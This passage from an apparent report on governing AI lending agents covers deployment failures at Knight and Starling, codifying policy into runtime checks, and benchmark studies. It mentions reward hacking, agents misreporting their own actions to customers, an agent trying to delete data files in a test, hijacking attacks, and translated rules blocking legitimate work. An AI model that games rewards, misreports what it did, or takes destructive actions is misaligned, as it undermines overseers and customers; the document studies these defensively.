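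This kind of fault is harder to see in a trained model, because part of the policy is in the model's training objective. Aldridge and Krawciw give the example of fraud detection, where a bank must weigh the cost of missing a fraud against the cost of blocking an honest customer. Suppose a missed fraud costs $500 and a wrongly blocked payment costs $50 in lost business. If *p* is the probability of fraud, blocking is worthwhile when *p* × $500 is greater than (1 − *p*) × $50, or when *p* is above about 9.1%. Now suppose the team enters $5 for a blocked payment, because lost goodwill never appears in a loss report. The threshold falls to about 1%. The model would catch more fraud, so its results might look excellent, but it would also block many customers whom the bank's managers would have let through. Aldridge and Krawciw therefore want someone outside the model's team to approve these costs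 before deployment.

### Faults in the running system

Even a correct specification has to be deployed to every server that applies it. Suppose engineers lower the lender's ceiling from 45% to 40% on three of the four servers that run the rules service, but leave the fourth unchanged. If the servers share the work equally, the outdated one handles 2,500 applications a month. If 4% of those applicants have ratios between 40% and 45% and otherwise qualify, the lender wrongly approves 100 loans a month.

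A tester who submits one application at 42% has a three-in-four chance of seeing the right answer. Comparing decisions across servers is the reliable check, because three of them would refuse everyone in that band and the fourth would refuse nobody for being in it.

Knight lost over $460 million to this kind of mistake in 2012. Starting on 27 July, its technicians installed new code on the servers that sent orders to the market, but one technician missed one of the eight servers. Knight had no written procedure requiring a second technician to check the installation, and nobody noticed. The new code reused a software switch that had once activated Power Peg, a function Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. In 2005 Knight had also moved the code that stopped Power Peg once an order was filled, without retesting the function afterwards.

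On 1 August the switch turned on the new code on seven servers and Power Peg on the eighth. While processing 212 customer orders, Knight's system made over 4 million trades in about 45 minutes, according to the SEC. Knight lost roughly $10 million a minute. A second person comparing the eight servers would probably have prevented the failure, which required neither sophisticated software nor a subtle error.

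Starling's fault was less dramatic but lasted much longer, from July 2017 to January 2023. Banks check customers against lists of people under financial sanctions, and Starling's written policy was to use the lists issued by the UK, the EU, the UN and the US Treasury. But a wrong setting limited the check of individual customers to people on the UK list with UK citizenship or residency. That was 39 people out of 3,088, or 1.3%, according to the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024). At least one person under sanctions opened an account while the setting was wrong.

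Starling kept no record of testing its sanctions screening system, either at launch or later. In March 2021 the FCA wrote to the bank that its screening was narrower than its policy, and told it to update the policy and assess whether to screen more widely. From July 2022 the system produced no sanctions alerts for individual customers, and the bank's second line noticed this only in a review seven months later.

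The absence of alerts was implausible even if Starling had no sanctioned customers, because alerts of this kind are usually false matches between similar names, which a working system produces steadily. When Starling corrected the setting and screened 3.5 million customers again, it got about 48,000 alerts, or roughly 14 for every 1,000 customers. Anyone with a weekly count of alerts could have seen that something was wrong, but Starling did not produce one.

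The same reasoning applies to the lender. If its rules service suddenly stopped refusing anyone for a high debt-to-income ratio, the operations team should suspect a fault in the service before concluding that the lender is attracting better applicants.

### When the action is not the one that passed the check

Now suppose the applicant has no bonus or hidden debts, so her ratio of 38% is correct. The rules service passes her loan of $12,000 over three years. Before the agent books it, she asks to repay over two years instead. The agent changes the term as she asked and calls the booking tool. The tool confirms that a pass exists for her application and books the loan.

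At the same interest rate, her monthly payment rises from about $400 to about $566. Her ratio is now ($1,500 + $566) / $5,000 = 41.3%, over the ceiling. The policy was clear, the specification was correct, and all four servers had the right number. But the pass was for a different loan, and the booking tool checked only that a pass existed.

The lender could detect this by comparing the amount, term and payment of every booked loan with those on its pass each day. There should be no differences. It is better to make the booking tool refuse any loan that doesn't match its pass. The next section explains this kind of check.

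Knight had controls over orders before they reached the faulty software, but it did not compare the orders leaving that software with the orders going in. Another part of its system had detected that the 212 customer orders were complete, but this information never reached the part that kept trading.

Knight also had warnings that nobody was responsible for acting on. Before the market opened on 1 August, an internal system sent staff 97 e-mails that named the faulty software and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. Once trading began, senior staff saw a large position building up in an account with a $2 million limit. The limit was not connected to anything that could stop orders, and the monitoring screen did not display it, so the person watching had to remember it.

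A firm that logs every step of its agent could easily end up in the same position. The lender's agent makes 80,000 tool calls a month, and a log of them will contain many messages that look harmless to anyone who doesn't know what they mean. In the trace, a message counts as a control only if a named person must read it and can act on it, or if a program reads it and acts on it automatically.

### What is known about firms using AI today

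Agents would illustrate this better, but no regulator seems to have published a comparable account of one failing in live work at a regulated firm in 2026. The insurer's agent described earlier, which tried to delete data files, did so in a test. In its *Response to Consultation* on the FSB's June draft, Certavixx Technologies complained that the draft's case studies were all success stories and asked for at least one in which a control had failed.

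The absence of cases is weak evidence that agents are safe. Few firms let agents approve customers or move money, so there have been few opportunities for serious failures. Official accounts are also slow to appear. The SEC published its order on Knight 14 months after the event. The FCA published its notice on Starling 20 months after the bank found the fault, which had by then gone undetected for five and a half years. On that timetable, if an agent began making wrong decisions this year, no public document might describe them until 2028 or later.

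The best recent evidence comes from the FCA's publication of 19 October 2026, which covers AI in general and followed a recommendation from the House of Commons Treasury Committee. The publication draws on the FCA's supervisory work, its programmes for testing AI with firms and an online survey, and includes 20 short case studies, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

Its main criticisms correspond closely to the four questions in the trace. Some firms had deployed AI tools before deciding who governed them, and their staff then had no clear way to escalate a problem or challenge a decision. National Law Review reports that the FCA found adding governance afterwards left gaps in accountability, so it was unclear who owned the result. Some firms had no formal process for testing, challenging and approving a use of AI, so nobody had to check the translation. The same firms had gaps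 in their documentation, which leaves an auditor little evidence to examine.

The FCA's examples of good practice include continuous monitoring, clear escalation routes and adapting risk frameworks where necessary so that existing controls remain suitable. Presumably it included the last because some firms don't update their controls when their systems change. The lender would be doing the same if it let its agent alter loan terms but kept a booking check designed for an agent that couldn't.

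These findings show that the problems exist, but not how common they are. The phrase "some firms" doesn't specify a number, and the FCA chose its examples to be instructive. Aldridge and Krawciw give numbers, but their two sources differ greatly in quality.

Aldridge and Krawciw's headline figure comes from an informal LinkedIn poll in May 2026, in which 88% of finance professionals reported having no operational governance framework for agentic AI and none were unaware that their firm or industry was using it. People chose whether to answer, and the paper does not give the number who did, so the 88% could be 22 out of 25 people. Aldridge and Krawciw argue that the true gap is probably wider, because people who follow AI closely were more likely to take part. That may be right, but people who are unhappy with their firm's governance also have more reason to answer, which would push the figure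 up. Several respondents could also work at the same firm. The poll is best treated as anecdotal evidence.

Their other source is more reliable because anyone can check it and the sample does not depend on who chose to respond. They examined public filings by 100 of the largest US money managers and found that 75 disclosed some use of AI. Of those 75, 24 (32%) also disclosed a formal governance policy. But this figure only measures disclosure, so some of the other 51 managers may have a policy that they did not mention, and some of the 24 may have one that nobody applies. It also covers all AI, not just agents.

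Both figures are consistent with the Bank of England's finding that 94% of the firms in its full survey had firm-wide AI policies, principles or standards. A firm can have an AI policy but no working framework for agents, so the firm's answer to the Bank and an employee's report that the framework is missing can both be true.

### Why nobody may own the whole action

Most large firms divide risk by type. Model risk staff handle models, cyber security staff handle access, operations staff handle processing, and compliance staff handle law and policy. A loan made by an AI agent involves all four types of risk at once.

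Four teams could each report that their controls worked on the loan whose term changed from three years to two. Model risk validated the default model, and its estimate was sound. Cyber security confirmed that the agent had valid credentials and permission to use the booking tool. Operations saw the application go through in the normal time. Compliance had approved the policy with its 40% ceiling. The lender would still have made a loan at 41.3%, and no team was responsible for checking that the agent had booked the same loan it checked.

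Certavixx Technologies describes this problem in its reply to the FSB, saying that each function sees a component and none is accountable for the authority the firm has given the whole system. It argues that this gap in accountability is likely to grow where model risk guidance excludes agents, as it now does in the US, because a model risk team can then reasonably decline responsibility for them. This is one company's opinion, offered without data, but it fits what happened at Starling.

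The clearest example at Starling is a breach separate from the sanctions fault. In September 2021, Starling agreed to a formal FCA requirement not to open accounts for high-risk customers while it improved its anti-money-laundering controls. It then opened 54,359 accounts for 49,183 such customers. A consultancy that Starling hired to find out why reported that several senior managers had different ideas about who was responsible for the requirement. It also found that the engineers who had to change the bank's systems did not know the requirement existed, and that internal audit did not learn of it until late 2022. According to the FCA, Starling accepted these findings.

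The engineers made the key changes to the bank's systems and controls. An engineer who doesn't know the reason for a change can't easily spot that an instruction omits part of the requirement, or judge how serious a failure would be. The lender's engineers might likewise see "compare ratio with 0.40" as one setting among hundreds. Starling's breaches fell sharply after it introduced daily automated checks in 2023, although it did not report a month without any breaches until April 2024.

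The obvious remedy is to make one person responsible for the whole action, from the application to the booked loan. This could be the head of lending operations. Model risk and cyber security would still test their own parts and report what they find, because no one person is likely to be expert in default models, access permissions and credit law, and a validator who reported to the head of lending would be less independent. Certavixx Technologies' proposal to assess the whole system, which resembles the assurance by use discussed earlier, would define what that person is responsible for.

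Naming an owner is not enough. In March 2012, Knight's chief executive signed the annual certification that the market-access rule required. He had a report with supporting certifications from eight senior employees, and all of them believed that Knight complied. But none of the reviews behind those certifications had considered whether the order software could malfunction, and it did less than five months later. The lender's owner would need direct evidence from the trace, such as the daily count of loans whose terms differ from their passes, and the authority to stop the agent when that count is above zero.

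## Turning written policy into limits and checks on the agent

The daily comparison of loans with their passes finds a bad loan only after the applicant owes the money. To block such a loan beforehand, the lender needs codified policy, which is written policy expressed as rules a computer can apply and test. It also needs runtime checks, which check the agent's proposed actions against those rules before the actions take effect. Much of the work of setting these up comes before anyone writes code.

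### Defining what the agent may do

Knight Capital went wrong by starting from the controls it already had. The lender should start with a purpose statement, which sets out what the agent is for and where its authority ends. Besides the limits on tools and actions described earlier, the OCC's framework suggests covering who may use the system and which data it may reach, according to Mayer Brown. The lender's statement might read:

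> The agent prepares applications for personal loans and proposes an outcome. It may fetch the applicant's credit file, ask her for documents and request a decision from the rules service. It must not change a verified income figure, book a loan on terms that the rules service has not approved, or write to anyone but the applicant. It must hand the case to a person if the applicant's documents conflict or she disputes a figure.

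A tester can try to break each of these limits, for example by submitting two payslips with different salaries and seeing whether the agent hands over the case.

The statement also helps staff recognise a wrong action that turned out well. Suppose the agent e-mails an applicant's employer, who confirms her salary. The figure is correct, but the agent has told her employer that she wants a loan. Under the OCC's framework, a bank may treat activity outside the approved purpose as a control failure even when the result looks reasonable.

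The Paypers reports that the FCA's examples of poor practice include building AI tools without a clearly defined need. A firm without such a need would struggle to write a purpose statement, so it makes sense to require one before the firm builds or buys a tool.

The lender then enters the agent in an inventory. The OCC's framework describes one that links each use to its owner, provider, permissions, deployment status, monitoring and fallback. The lender's entry could look like this:

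| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Use | Preparing personal-loan applications and proposing outcomes |
| Owner | Head of lending operations |
| Providers | The agent's vendor, and the company whose language model the vendor uses |
| Tools | Credit-file lookup, document request, e-mail to the applicant, rules service, booking tool |
| Data | The applicant's own documents and credit file, and no other customer's records |
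| Permissions | May read these data and request a booking; may not edit verified figures |
| Status | Live, with the version and date of approval |
| Monitoring and fallback | Daily comparison of loans with passes; staff process applications by hand if the agent stops |

An inventory that staff update from memory will soon be wrong. The lender can avoid this by comparing the entry each day with the agent's actual access settings, so the owner hears the next morning if an engineer has connected a sixth tool. Mayer Brown also advises banks to keep the vendor's contract consistent with the inventory and to list each agent a vendor deploys as a separate use.

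### Separating rules from judgments

Next, the lender classifies each sentence of its lending policy as a rule or a judgment. A sentence is a rule if two competent employees with the same file would always reach the same answer, and a judgment if they could reasonably disagree. "A person must approve loans over $15,000" is a rule. "Take particular care with applicants in financial difficulty" is a judgment, and turning it into code would mean inventing a definition of financial difficulty.

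Many requirements can be checked partly by code and partly only by judgment. Under Regulation E, which covers electronic payments in the US, a customer may report an error by phone. If her bank requires written confirmation, it must tell her so during the call and give her the address. Code can check whether the agent recorded giving this notice before it filed the dispute, but it takes judgment to decide whether the customer could have understood the notice.

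In *CXBench*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used this kind of split to build a test of customer-service agents in regulated industries. They extracted 55 obligations from regulatory texts and merged duplicates to get 53 "rule cards". Each card has an identifier, a citation, the obligation, the evidence that would show compliance, and either a fixed check or a checklist item for a language model to judge. Three software-engineering experts reviewed the cards. A bank could copy the format but should have its compliance lawyers do the review.

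### Working through the debt-to-income rule

Even the 40% ceiling, which looks like the easiest rule in the lender's policy to codify, depends on how income is defined. Suppose an applicant's debts, including the new loan, would cost her $1,640 a month. Her salary is $4,000 a month, and last year her employer also paid her a bonus worth $200 a month. Her ratio is 39% if the bonus counts as income and 41% if it doesn't, so she can get the loan only if it counts. The policy refers to "regular monthly income" and doesn't mention bonuses.

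An engineer could easily settle the matter without noticing, because the code would run without errors either way.

One way to find such ambiguities is to have two analysts independently code the rule from the written policy, then run both versions on last month's 10,000 applications. Suppose the versions give different results for 60 of them. Someone who reads those 60 files will quickly see that most involve bonuses. This method takes little work and doesn't require anyone to foresee the problem. It will miss an ambiguity that both analysts resolve in the same way, so it helps if one works in lending and the other in compliance.

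The credit committee should settle the question because it owns the policy and chose the 40%. Compliance should check the answer against the law. Regulation B, for instance, bars a lender from discounting income because it comes from part-time work, although the lender may consider whether the income is likely to continue. Suppose the committee decides that a bonus counts only if the employer paid one in each of the last two years, and that the lender will use the smaller of the two, divided by 12. The analysts can then write tests on both sides of the boundary, all with debts of $1,640 and a salary of $4,000:

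| Bonus two years ago | Bonus last year | Monthly income | Ratio | Correct result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $2,400 | $4,000 | 41% | Refuse |
| $2,400 | $2,400 | $4,200 | 39.0% | Pass |
| $1,200 | $2,400 | $4,100 | Exactly 40% | Pass |
| $1,188 | $2,400 | $4,099 | 40.01% | Refuse |
| Not known | $2,400 | Not known | Not known | Refer to a person |

The case at exactly 40% would reveal the error if a programmer wrote "40% or more" where the policy says "above 40%". The case at 40.01% would reveal whether the program rounds to a whole percentage before comparing.

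In pseudocode, the rule and the check that enforces it might look like this:

```
RULE DTI-01, version 3
SOURCE: Lending policy 4.2, "Refuse if debt-to-income would exceed 40%"

When the agent requests a decision on a loan:
    income = verified regular monthly income
    debts  = verified monthly debts + monthly payment on this loan
    if income or debts is missing, or income is zero:
        REFER to a person
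    else if debts x 100 > income x 40:
        REFUSE, reason: "debt payments too high for income"
    else:
        ISSUE A PASS for this applicant, amount, term and payment,
        usable once, within 24 hours

When the agent requests a booking:
    if no unused, unexpired pass matches the loan exactly:
        BLOCK
```

When the agent changed the loan's term from three years to two, the loan no longer matched its pass, so the last two lines would have stopped it.

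How a check handles missing data matters as much as the 40% limit. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) describes a system that turns written policy into checks on an agent's tool calls, and distinguishes two kinds of check. A prohibition blocks an action while a condition holds, such as a ratio above 40%. A precondition blocks the action until a condition holds, such as a ratio known to be 40% or less. The two give the same result when the data are complete, but when the ratio is missing, the prohibition lets the loan through and the precondition blocks it. If 2% of the lender's applications lacked an income figure, a prohibition would let 200 applications a month through without checking their ratio, and would show no error message.

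The figures also need to come from a source other than the agent. The checks in *NOMOS* accept facts only from tool results and the customer's own messages, so an agent cannot get past a check by claiming that the customer agreed. A lender should be stricter about customers' messages, because an applicant has a reason to overstate her income. Even then, the rule can still give a wrong result if an input is wrong, as the misread bonus showed.

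### How well agents follow written instructions

A firm could avoid most of this work by putting the policy in the agent's instructions. This costs almost nothing, staff can change the wording in minutes, and it works even for judgments that nobody could reduce to fixed rules. But it doesn't guarantee compliance, because the agent may overlook or misapply any instruction.

The best-known tests of how well agents follow company policy are the τ-bench family, from Sierra, which sells customer-service agents. The agent receives a written policy and a set of tools, then serves a customer played by another language model. The test compares the final state of the company's database with the correct one. Leading models routinely complete over 80% of the airline, retail and telecom tasks on the first attempt, according to Sierra's *τ-knowledge* (2026).

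Agents do much worse on the banking version. *τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) contains 97 tasks for an imaginary bank with 698 policy and product documents. The average task requires about 19 documents and between nine and ten tool calls. In March 2026 the best agent completed 25.5% of the tasks at the first attempt, and no agent completed more than 13.4% in all four attempts. When the researchers gave the agents exactly the documents each task needed, the best score rose only to 39.7%, so finding the policy was not the only difficulty. In one task, a customer wants to dispute a transaction and raise her credit limit, but the bank automatically rejects increases while a dispute is open. Many agents carried out the requests in the order she made them.

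Scores have since risen. Sierra later reported 37.4% for GPT-5.5, and by the start of December Qwen3.8 Max led Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark* with 51.3%. The best score has about doubled in nine months, though the comparison is rough because the test set-ups differ. The best agent still fails nearly half the tasks.

These scores don't directly measure how often agents break rules. An agent can fail a task by recommending a savings account with a poor interest rate, which doesn't break any policy. It can also pass without understanding the policy. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) reports that an agent that did nothing would score 38% on the airline tasks of the original τ-bench, because the correct response to many requests was to leave the database unchanged.

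*CXBench* tested seven models on 120 tasks, 20 of them in banking, and scored the outcome and the process separately. The agents reached the right outcome in 582 of 840 runs but broke at least one process rule in 466 of those, or 80%. In banking, they reached the right outcome in 132 of 140 runs but followed every rule in only 8 of those. A bank that checked only the outcome, such as whether the agent had filed the right dispute, would miss the rule violations in the other 124.

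The 80% figure needs some caution. In 329 of the 466 runs, only the language model acting as judge found a fault, and that judge disagreed with a human expert on about one in eight of the runs used to develop it. The other 137 runs failed a fixed check, and they make up 24% of the runs with the right outcome. Some of the fixed checks are the benchmark's own controls rather than legal duties, and the models tested did not include the strongest now available. Even so, 24% is far too high for a bank to rely on instructions alone.

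*The Harness Is the Model* (Huyut, 2026) is the closest test to a bank's everyday work, and its results are more encouraging. Huyut simulated a retail bank with a 40-section manual based mostly on EU law, and ran four open-weight models through 156 cases in five set-ups. With the whole manual in their instructions, the agents violated it in 9.6% of cases. They almost never skipped a required step, such as confirming a customer's identity, and most violations were of rules that involve dates. For instance, EU customers can withdraw from a consumer loan within 14 days, and the agents often miscounted the days in all five set-ups.

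Huyut used mid-sized models with their reasoning switched off, so stronger models may count better. But firms don't need a language model to count days, because ordinary code does it perfectly. Huyut concludes that rules that depend on arithmetic should be written in code.

He also found that when the agents had to search for the policy, they violated it in 17.1% of the cases where the search found no relevant section, against 10.3% where it found one. A bank whose policies are too long to fit in an agent's instructions should expect similar trouble. In 26% of all violations, the agent told the customer it had not done what it had just done. Typically it processed a late withdrawal and then explained that the deadline had passed. The scripted follow-up messages may have invited such denials, so the exact rate is uncertain. Testers should still check what the agent did, because its messages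 can be wrong.

Most customers in these tests are honest. *FraudBench* (Pai and Xian, 2026) instead tests how a banking agent responds when a caller tries to talk it into something unsafe and the right response may be to refuse.

### Training, a reviewer model and a rules service

A firm that trains its own model can build policy into the training. In reinforcement learning, a reward function scores the model's behaviour, and the model learns to do whatever scores well. The model then tends to follow the policy without a reminder, but nobody can locate the 40% ceiling inside it, and changing the ceiling requires retraining. The example lender can't use this method for its agent because it doesn't control the vendor's model.

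Training can also teach an agent the wrong behavior. Suppose a lender rewards its agent for every application that passes the rules service. The agent might learn to keep asking for payslips until it receives one with a bonus on it. AI researchers call this reward hacking, which means finding an unintended way to score well. It is one reason Aldridge and Krawciw want firms to review a reward function as strictly as any other risk policy.

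Another option is a second language model that reviews each action the agent proposes. It can assess wording and context, which fixed rules cannot. When Huyut added a reviewer that used the same model as the agent, violations fell from 9.6% to 6.4%, and the agents did not wrongly refuse more customers. On the 14-day rule, agents handled 66.7% of cases correctly with or without the reviewer, presumably because it miscounted the days as they did. The reviewer also increased the text the models had to process by about 80%. Yu, Kim and Choi rebuilt a different reviewer, PolicyGuard, and found that it made simulated conversations take 74% longer on average.

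The remaining option is a deterministic rules service, which always gives the same answer for the same inputs and must approve an action before it executes. Firms can write their own or use a policy engine, which is general-purpose software for evaluating rules kept separate from the rest of the program. If every route to the action goes through the service, a firm can be sure that no action breaks the rule as coded, given the facts the service received. No other method offers this assurance, and each check takes microseconds.

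Yu, Kim and Choi tested such checks on an agent with a fairly small open-weight model, using the airline and retail tasks from the τ-bench family. The checks reduced the share of the agent's changes that violated the policy from 66.3% to 2.6% in the airline tasks and from 30.8% to 6.9% in retail. The airline figures partly reflect a strict reading of the policy's rule on customer confirmation. On a looser reading, 36.8% of changes violated the policy without the checks, and the improvement was about half as large, though still large. The researchers work for the company that built the system, so independent tests would be welcome.

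The main drawback of fixed rules is that they also block legitimate work. In a banking test that included attempts to hijack the agent, the checks cut the share of attacks that succeeded from 46.5% to zero. In the same test without attacks, the share of tasks the agent completed fell from 79.2% to 70.8%, although with only 16 tasks this drop could be chance. One customer asked the agent to pay a bill, but the checks blocked the payment because the policy allowed payments only to people she had named or paid before, and the account number appeared only in the bill.

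A rules service also cannot show whether an agent's behaviour has changed, because it only limits what the agent may do. For example, an agent that began proposing refusals for good applicants would never breach the 40% ceiling. The lender can cover part of this gap by having its tool send a refusal only when the rules service or a person has supplied the reason, but it needs monitoring to cover the rest.

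The lender will need more than one of these methods, and could place its requirements as follows:

| Requirement | Where it goes | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse above 40% debt-to-income | Rules service | The rule is arithmetic on recorded figures |
| A person approves loans over $15,000 | Booking tool | It can check for the signature just before the loan exists |
| Give specific, true reasons for a refusal | The rules service supplies the reason, and a reviewer model compares the agent's letter with it | Code can select the reason but cannot assess the wording |
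| Hand over cases with conflicting documents | The agent's instructions, and code that compares salaries across documents | Code catches different figures but not every conflict |
| Write politely and plainly | The agent's instructions | A lapse does little harm and is easy to correct |

### Can a language model write the rules?

Coding a long policy by hand is slow, so firms will want language models to do it. Yu, Kim and Choi tested this by having a model read each clause of the airline and retail policies five times and propose rules. Their software checked the proposals for basic faults and found that 37% of the airline rules and 13% of the retail rules could not work as written. After the software had also merged duplicates and discarded rules that appeared in too few of the readings, 79 airline proposals became 10 rules and 53 retail proposals became 5.

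The faulty rules were often plausible. The retail policy required agents to verify a customer's identity before doing anything else. The model turned this into a rule that blocked every tool, including the ones that verify customers, until the agent had verified the customer, so no conversation could have got past that point. A much larger model made similar mistakes, including a rule that would have blocked all 14 airline tools.

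The software found these faults by comparing each rule with a list of the tools and what they do. It could not check whether a rule meant the same as the clause it came from. One telecom policy required agents to check that a bill was overdue before requesting payment. The model reversed this, producing a rule against requesting payment while a bill was overdue. The rule passed the automatic checks, and the researchers caught it only by replaying old conversations. In tasks that the agent had completed correctly, the rule would have blocked 47 of the 49 payment requests.

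The lender can do the same with its own rules before they go live. If a new version of the 40% rule would have refused 2,000 of last month's 4,000 approved applicants, the analysts should look for a coding mistake. Replay is weaker at finding rules that are too lenient, because a rule that never blocks anything causes no visible trouble. The boundary tests are meant to catch those rules.

None of this shows whether the model left something out, either. Yu, Kim and Choi cite an earlier system, AgentSpec, in which a language model wrote safety rules for agents that act in physical settings. The rules had a precision of 96% and a recall of 71%, so they raised few false alarms but missed about three in ten of the cases they should have caught. Other researchers have tried stronger methods, such as translating policy into formal logic and using a program to check it for contradictions. Such a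 program can prove that two rules conflict, but not that "regular income" excludes a bonus. For now, a sensible firm would let a language model write the first draft and have someone who knows the policy compare every clause with its rule.

### Linking each rule to its source

Each coded rule should be stored with the policy sentence it enforces and the version and date of the document that contains it. *NOMOS* stores the exact clause with each rule, and when it blocks an action it returns the clause to the agent, which can then try something permitted. The lender can also use these references to find what to change when a policy changes. If the credit committee lowers the ceiling to 38%, a search for "Lending policy 4.2" should find every rule, instruction and test that depends on it. The fourth server in the earlier example, which still used 45%, would have shown an old version number.

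The link should also record where a rule is stricter than the law, so that staff know they can relax the rule without breaking the law. Huyut does this for his simulated bank. For example, EU law requires a firm to warn a customer if a complex investment seems unsuitable for her, but his manual requires the agent to refuse the order.

In August 2026 the FCA launched a free service that lets a firm's software retrieve the text of the FCA Handbook, which contains the regulator's rules and guidance. Smith, writing for the FCA in *Making compliance simpler*, says firms could use the service to map rules to products, flag changes and supply AI tools with current text. This makes regulation machine-readable only in a modest sense, because software can now identify a rule and detect changes to its wording, but a person still has to decide what the rule requires of a particular loan.

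The service provides current and future versions of the Handbook but no past ones, according to the FCA's *Launch of Handbook API*. An auditor in 2028 therefore couldn't use it to check which text a UK bank's rule implemented in 2026. The bank should save its own dated copy of each provision when it codes the rule.

### Does code make policy falsely precise?

Some people object that codifying policy replaces judgment with false precision. A loan officer who reads that income must be "regular" can consider a nurse's overtime and a salesman's commission on their merits, while a program needs one definition for everyone. The program also treats its figures as exact. The rules service passes an applicant with a recorded income of $4,100 and debts of $1,640 because her calculated ratio is exactly 40%, but if the document model's income figures can be off by 2%, her true ratio could be anywhere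 from 39.2% to 40.8%.

The usual reply is that the policy was already precise, because the committee had written 40% into it, and officers would have applied the same cut-off less consistently. Coding the rule also forced the committee to decide how to treat bonuses, which individual officers had presumably been treating differently for years without telling anyone. The lender can now count how many people the definition affects and change it.

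This reply works for numerical limits but not for judgments, and the evidence suggests that translation tends to make policy stricter. In Huyut's manual, the law's warning became a refusal. In one test on a workplace-messaging system, Yu, Kim and Choi's software replaced a rule that never took effect with a broader one that did. Successful attacks fell from 15 in 105 to none, but the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed fell from 57.1% to 14.3%. A firm that looked only at violations would have called this a success. The policy's owner should therefore approve every place where the code is stricter than the text and see how many legitimate requests the stricter code blocks.

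Where a policy calls for judgment, code can check that an authorised person made the decision and recorded her reasons. The lender can handle borderline figures the same way, using a referral band like the one described earlier to send them to a person. If 200 applications a month fell within one percentage point of the ceiling and none would otherwise have gone to a person, monthly reviews would rise from 1,200 to 1,400.

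## Testing, approving and re-approving the system when it changes

The lender now has coded rules and a written purpose for its agent. Someone must still decide whether the whole system is fit to handle real applications, and how long that decision should stand. For the default model, a thorough validation can stand for some time, because the model gives the same estimate for the same figures until the lender retrains it. The agent's behaviour depends on several things that different people can change separately:

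- The vendor moves the agent to a newer language model.
- An engineer adds "avoid asking for unnecessary documents" to the agent's instructions. The agent stops requesting a second payslip, which might have shown that a bonus was a one-off.
- The credit bureau's lookup tool begins to return buy-now-pay-later debts.
- A large employer redesigns its payslips, and the document model reads pay for the year to date as pay for the month.
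- Engineers change the orchestration, which is the code that decides which component runs when. To save time, they let the agent write its summary before the credit file arrives.

Outsiders made three of these changes, and the lender might not hear about any of them. If each part changed four times a year on different dates, the system would change 20 times a year, or about every two and a half weeks, so a validation report from January would be out of date by February.

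### From test cases to live loans

Engineers can start by testing the components separately. They run the boundary cases through the rules service and compare the document model's figures with those staff have read by hand from, say, 500 payslips. They then test the whole chain, because the misread bonus got past a rules service that was working correctly. They run made-up applications from upload to booking in a copy of the system that cannot move real money. It helps if the copy's tools always return the same response to the same request. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) uses ten simulated tools in this way, so any difference between two runs of a task must come from the model.

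Such differences are common. In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026), four models each attempted 200 questions ten times. The most consistent, Claude Sonnet 4.5, averaged 2.3 different sequences of actions per question, and the least consistent, Llama 3.1 70B, averaged 4.2. A different sequence isn't necessarily a fault, since the lender's agent can fetch the credit file before or after the payslip. But results vary too. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026), one agent attempted 87 tasks five times each and passed 24 of them at least once, but only 12 every time. Running each task once would not have shown which tasks the agent could pass reliably.

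If the lender's agent mishandles a certain application in one run out of five, a single test has an 80% chance of missing the fault. That chance falls to 33% with five runs (0.8⁵) and 11% with ten.

A system can give the same result ten times and be wrong every time. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* reports 61 cases in which a model behaved consistently on a hard question, and 52 of them ended in a wrong answer. A high figure was inevitable, because the paper defined hard questions as those the models mostly got wrong. The lender needs to check results against known correct answers as well as repeat the tests.

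After these tests, the firm does a shadow run, in which the agent works on live applications without affecting them. The existing process still makes the decisions, and a dummy booking tool records what the agent would have done. The agent now has to cope with problems that nobody thought to include in the invented cases, such as blurred photographs and missing pages. But it can't ask applicants for anything, so, as with old files, the test of an application ends if the agent tries to request a document that the existing process didn't request.

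In a limited launch, the agent can write to applicants. The lender might give it a random 5% of applications, or 500 a month, with a person approving every outcome. If the lender instead gave it only applications for small loans from salaried people, good results would be weak evidence of how it would handle other applications.

The lender should write down the conditions for each step before it sees any results, because a team that has spent six months building an agent will find reasons to excuse a fault. Its conditions might be:

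| Stage | What the agent may affect | Move on if | Stop or go back if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests in a copy of the system | Nothing | Every boundary case is right, and no case leads to a forbidden action in ten runs | Any forbidden action occurs |
| Shadow run | Nothing | Checkers find no policy breach in 2,995 applications | They find a breach |
| Limited launch | 500 applications a month, with a person approving each outcome | Two months pass without a breach, and reviewers overturn under 2% of proposals | A loan differs from its pass, or reviewers overturn over 5% |
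| Full launch | All applications, with people reviewing the usual 1,200 | Any wider authority needs a new approval | A loan differs from its pass, or an untested change has gone live |

The lender can go back to the earlier system only if it has kept the old version of every part. If it restored the old instructions but left the new model in place, it would create a third system that nobody had tested.

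Sometimes a firm can't wait for all this. Under the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 26-2, 2026), banks generally validate a model before first using it, but an urgent business need may justify earlier use with limits or closer monitoring. The guidance excludes agents, but the same approach suits them. If a vendor withdrew a language model at short notice, the lender could let the replacement gather documents while people made the decisions.

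### How many clean tests are enough

The figure of 2,995 in the table comes from a calculation that treats trials as independent. If the agent breaks policy in a share *p* of applications, the chance that *n* trials are all clean is (1 − *p*)^n. The 95% upper bound on *p* is the value at which this chance falls to 5%, which is 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

| Clean trials, with no breach | Upper bound on the breach rate | Wrong decisions this allows in 10,000 applications |
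|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.95% | up to 295 |
| 299 | just under 1% | up to 100 |
| 2,995 | just under 0.1% | up to 10 |
| 29,956 | just under 0.01% | up to 1 |

Even after 2,995 clean trials, the lender could be making 10 wrong decisions a month. Supporting a claim of no more than one a month would take almost 30,000 clean trials, about three months' applications. Few firms will test that much before each release, which is another reason to put rules such as the 40% ceiling in code.

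If one trial produces a breach, the lender would need 473 trials in total, with no second breach, to support a rate under 1%. It would have to plan for the longer test in advance, because a team that keeps adding trials until it gets a good result will eventually get one. If engineers fix the fault, they need 299 new trials, not just a rerun of the failed case, because the fix changed the system.

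The lender receives 2,995 applications in about nine days, but at 15 minutes a file, one person would need about 19 weeks to check them. Code can check the fixed rules in every file, which leaves people to check the judgments.

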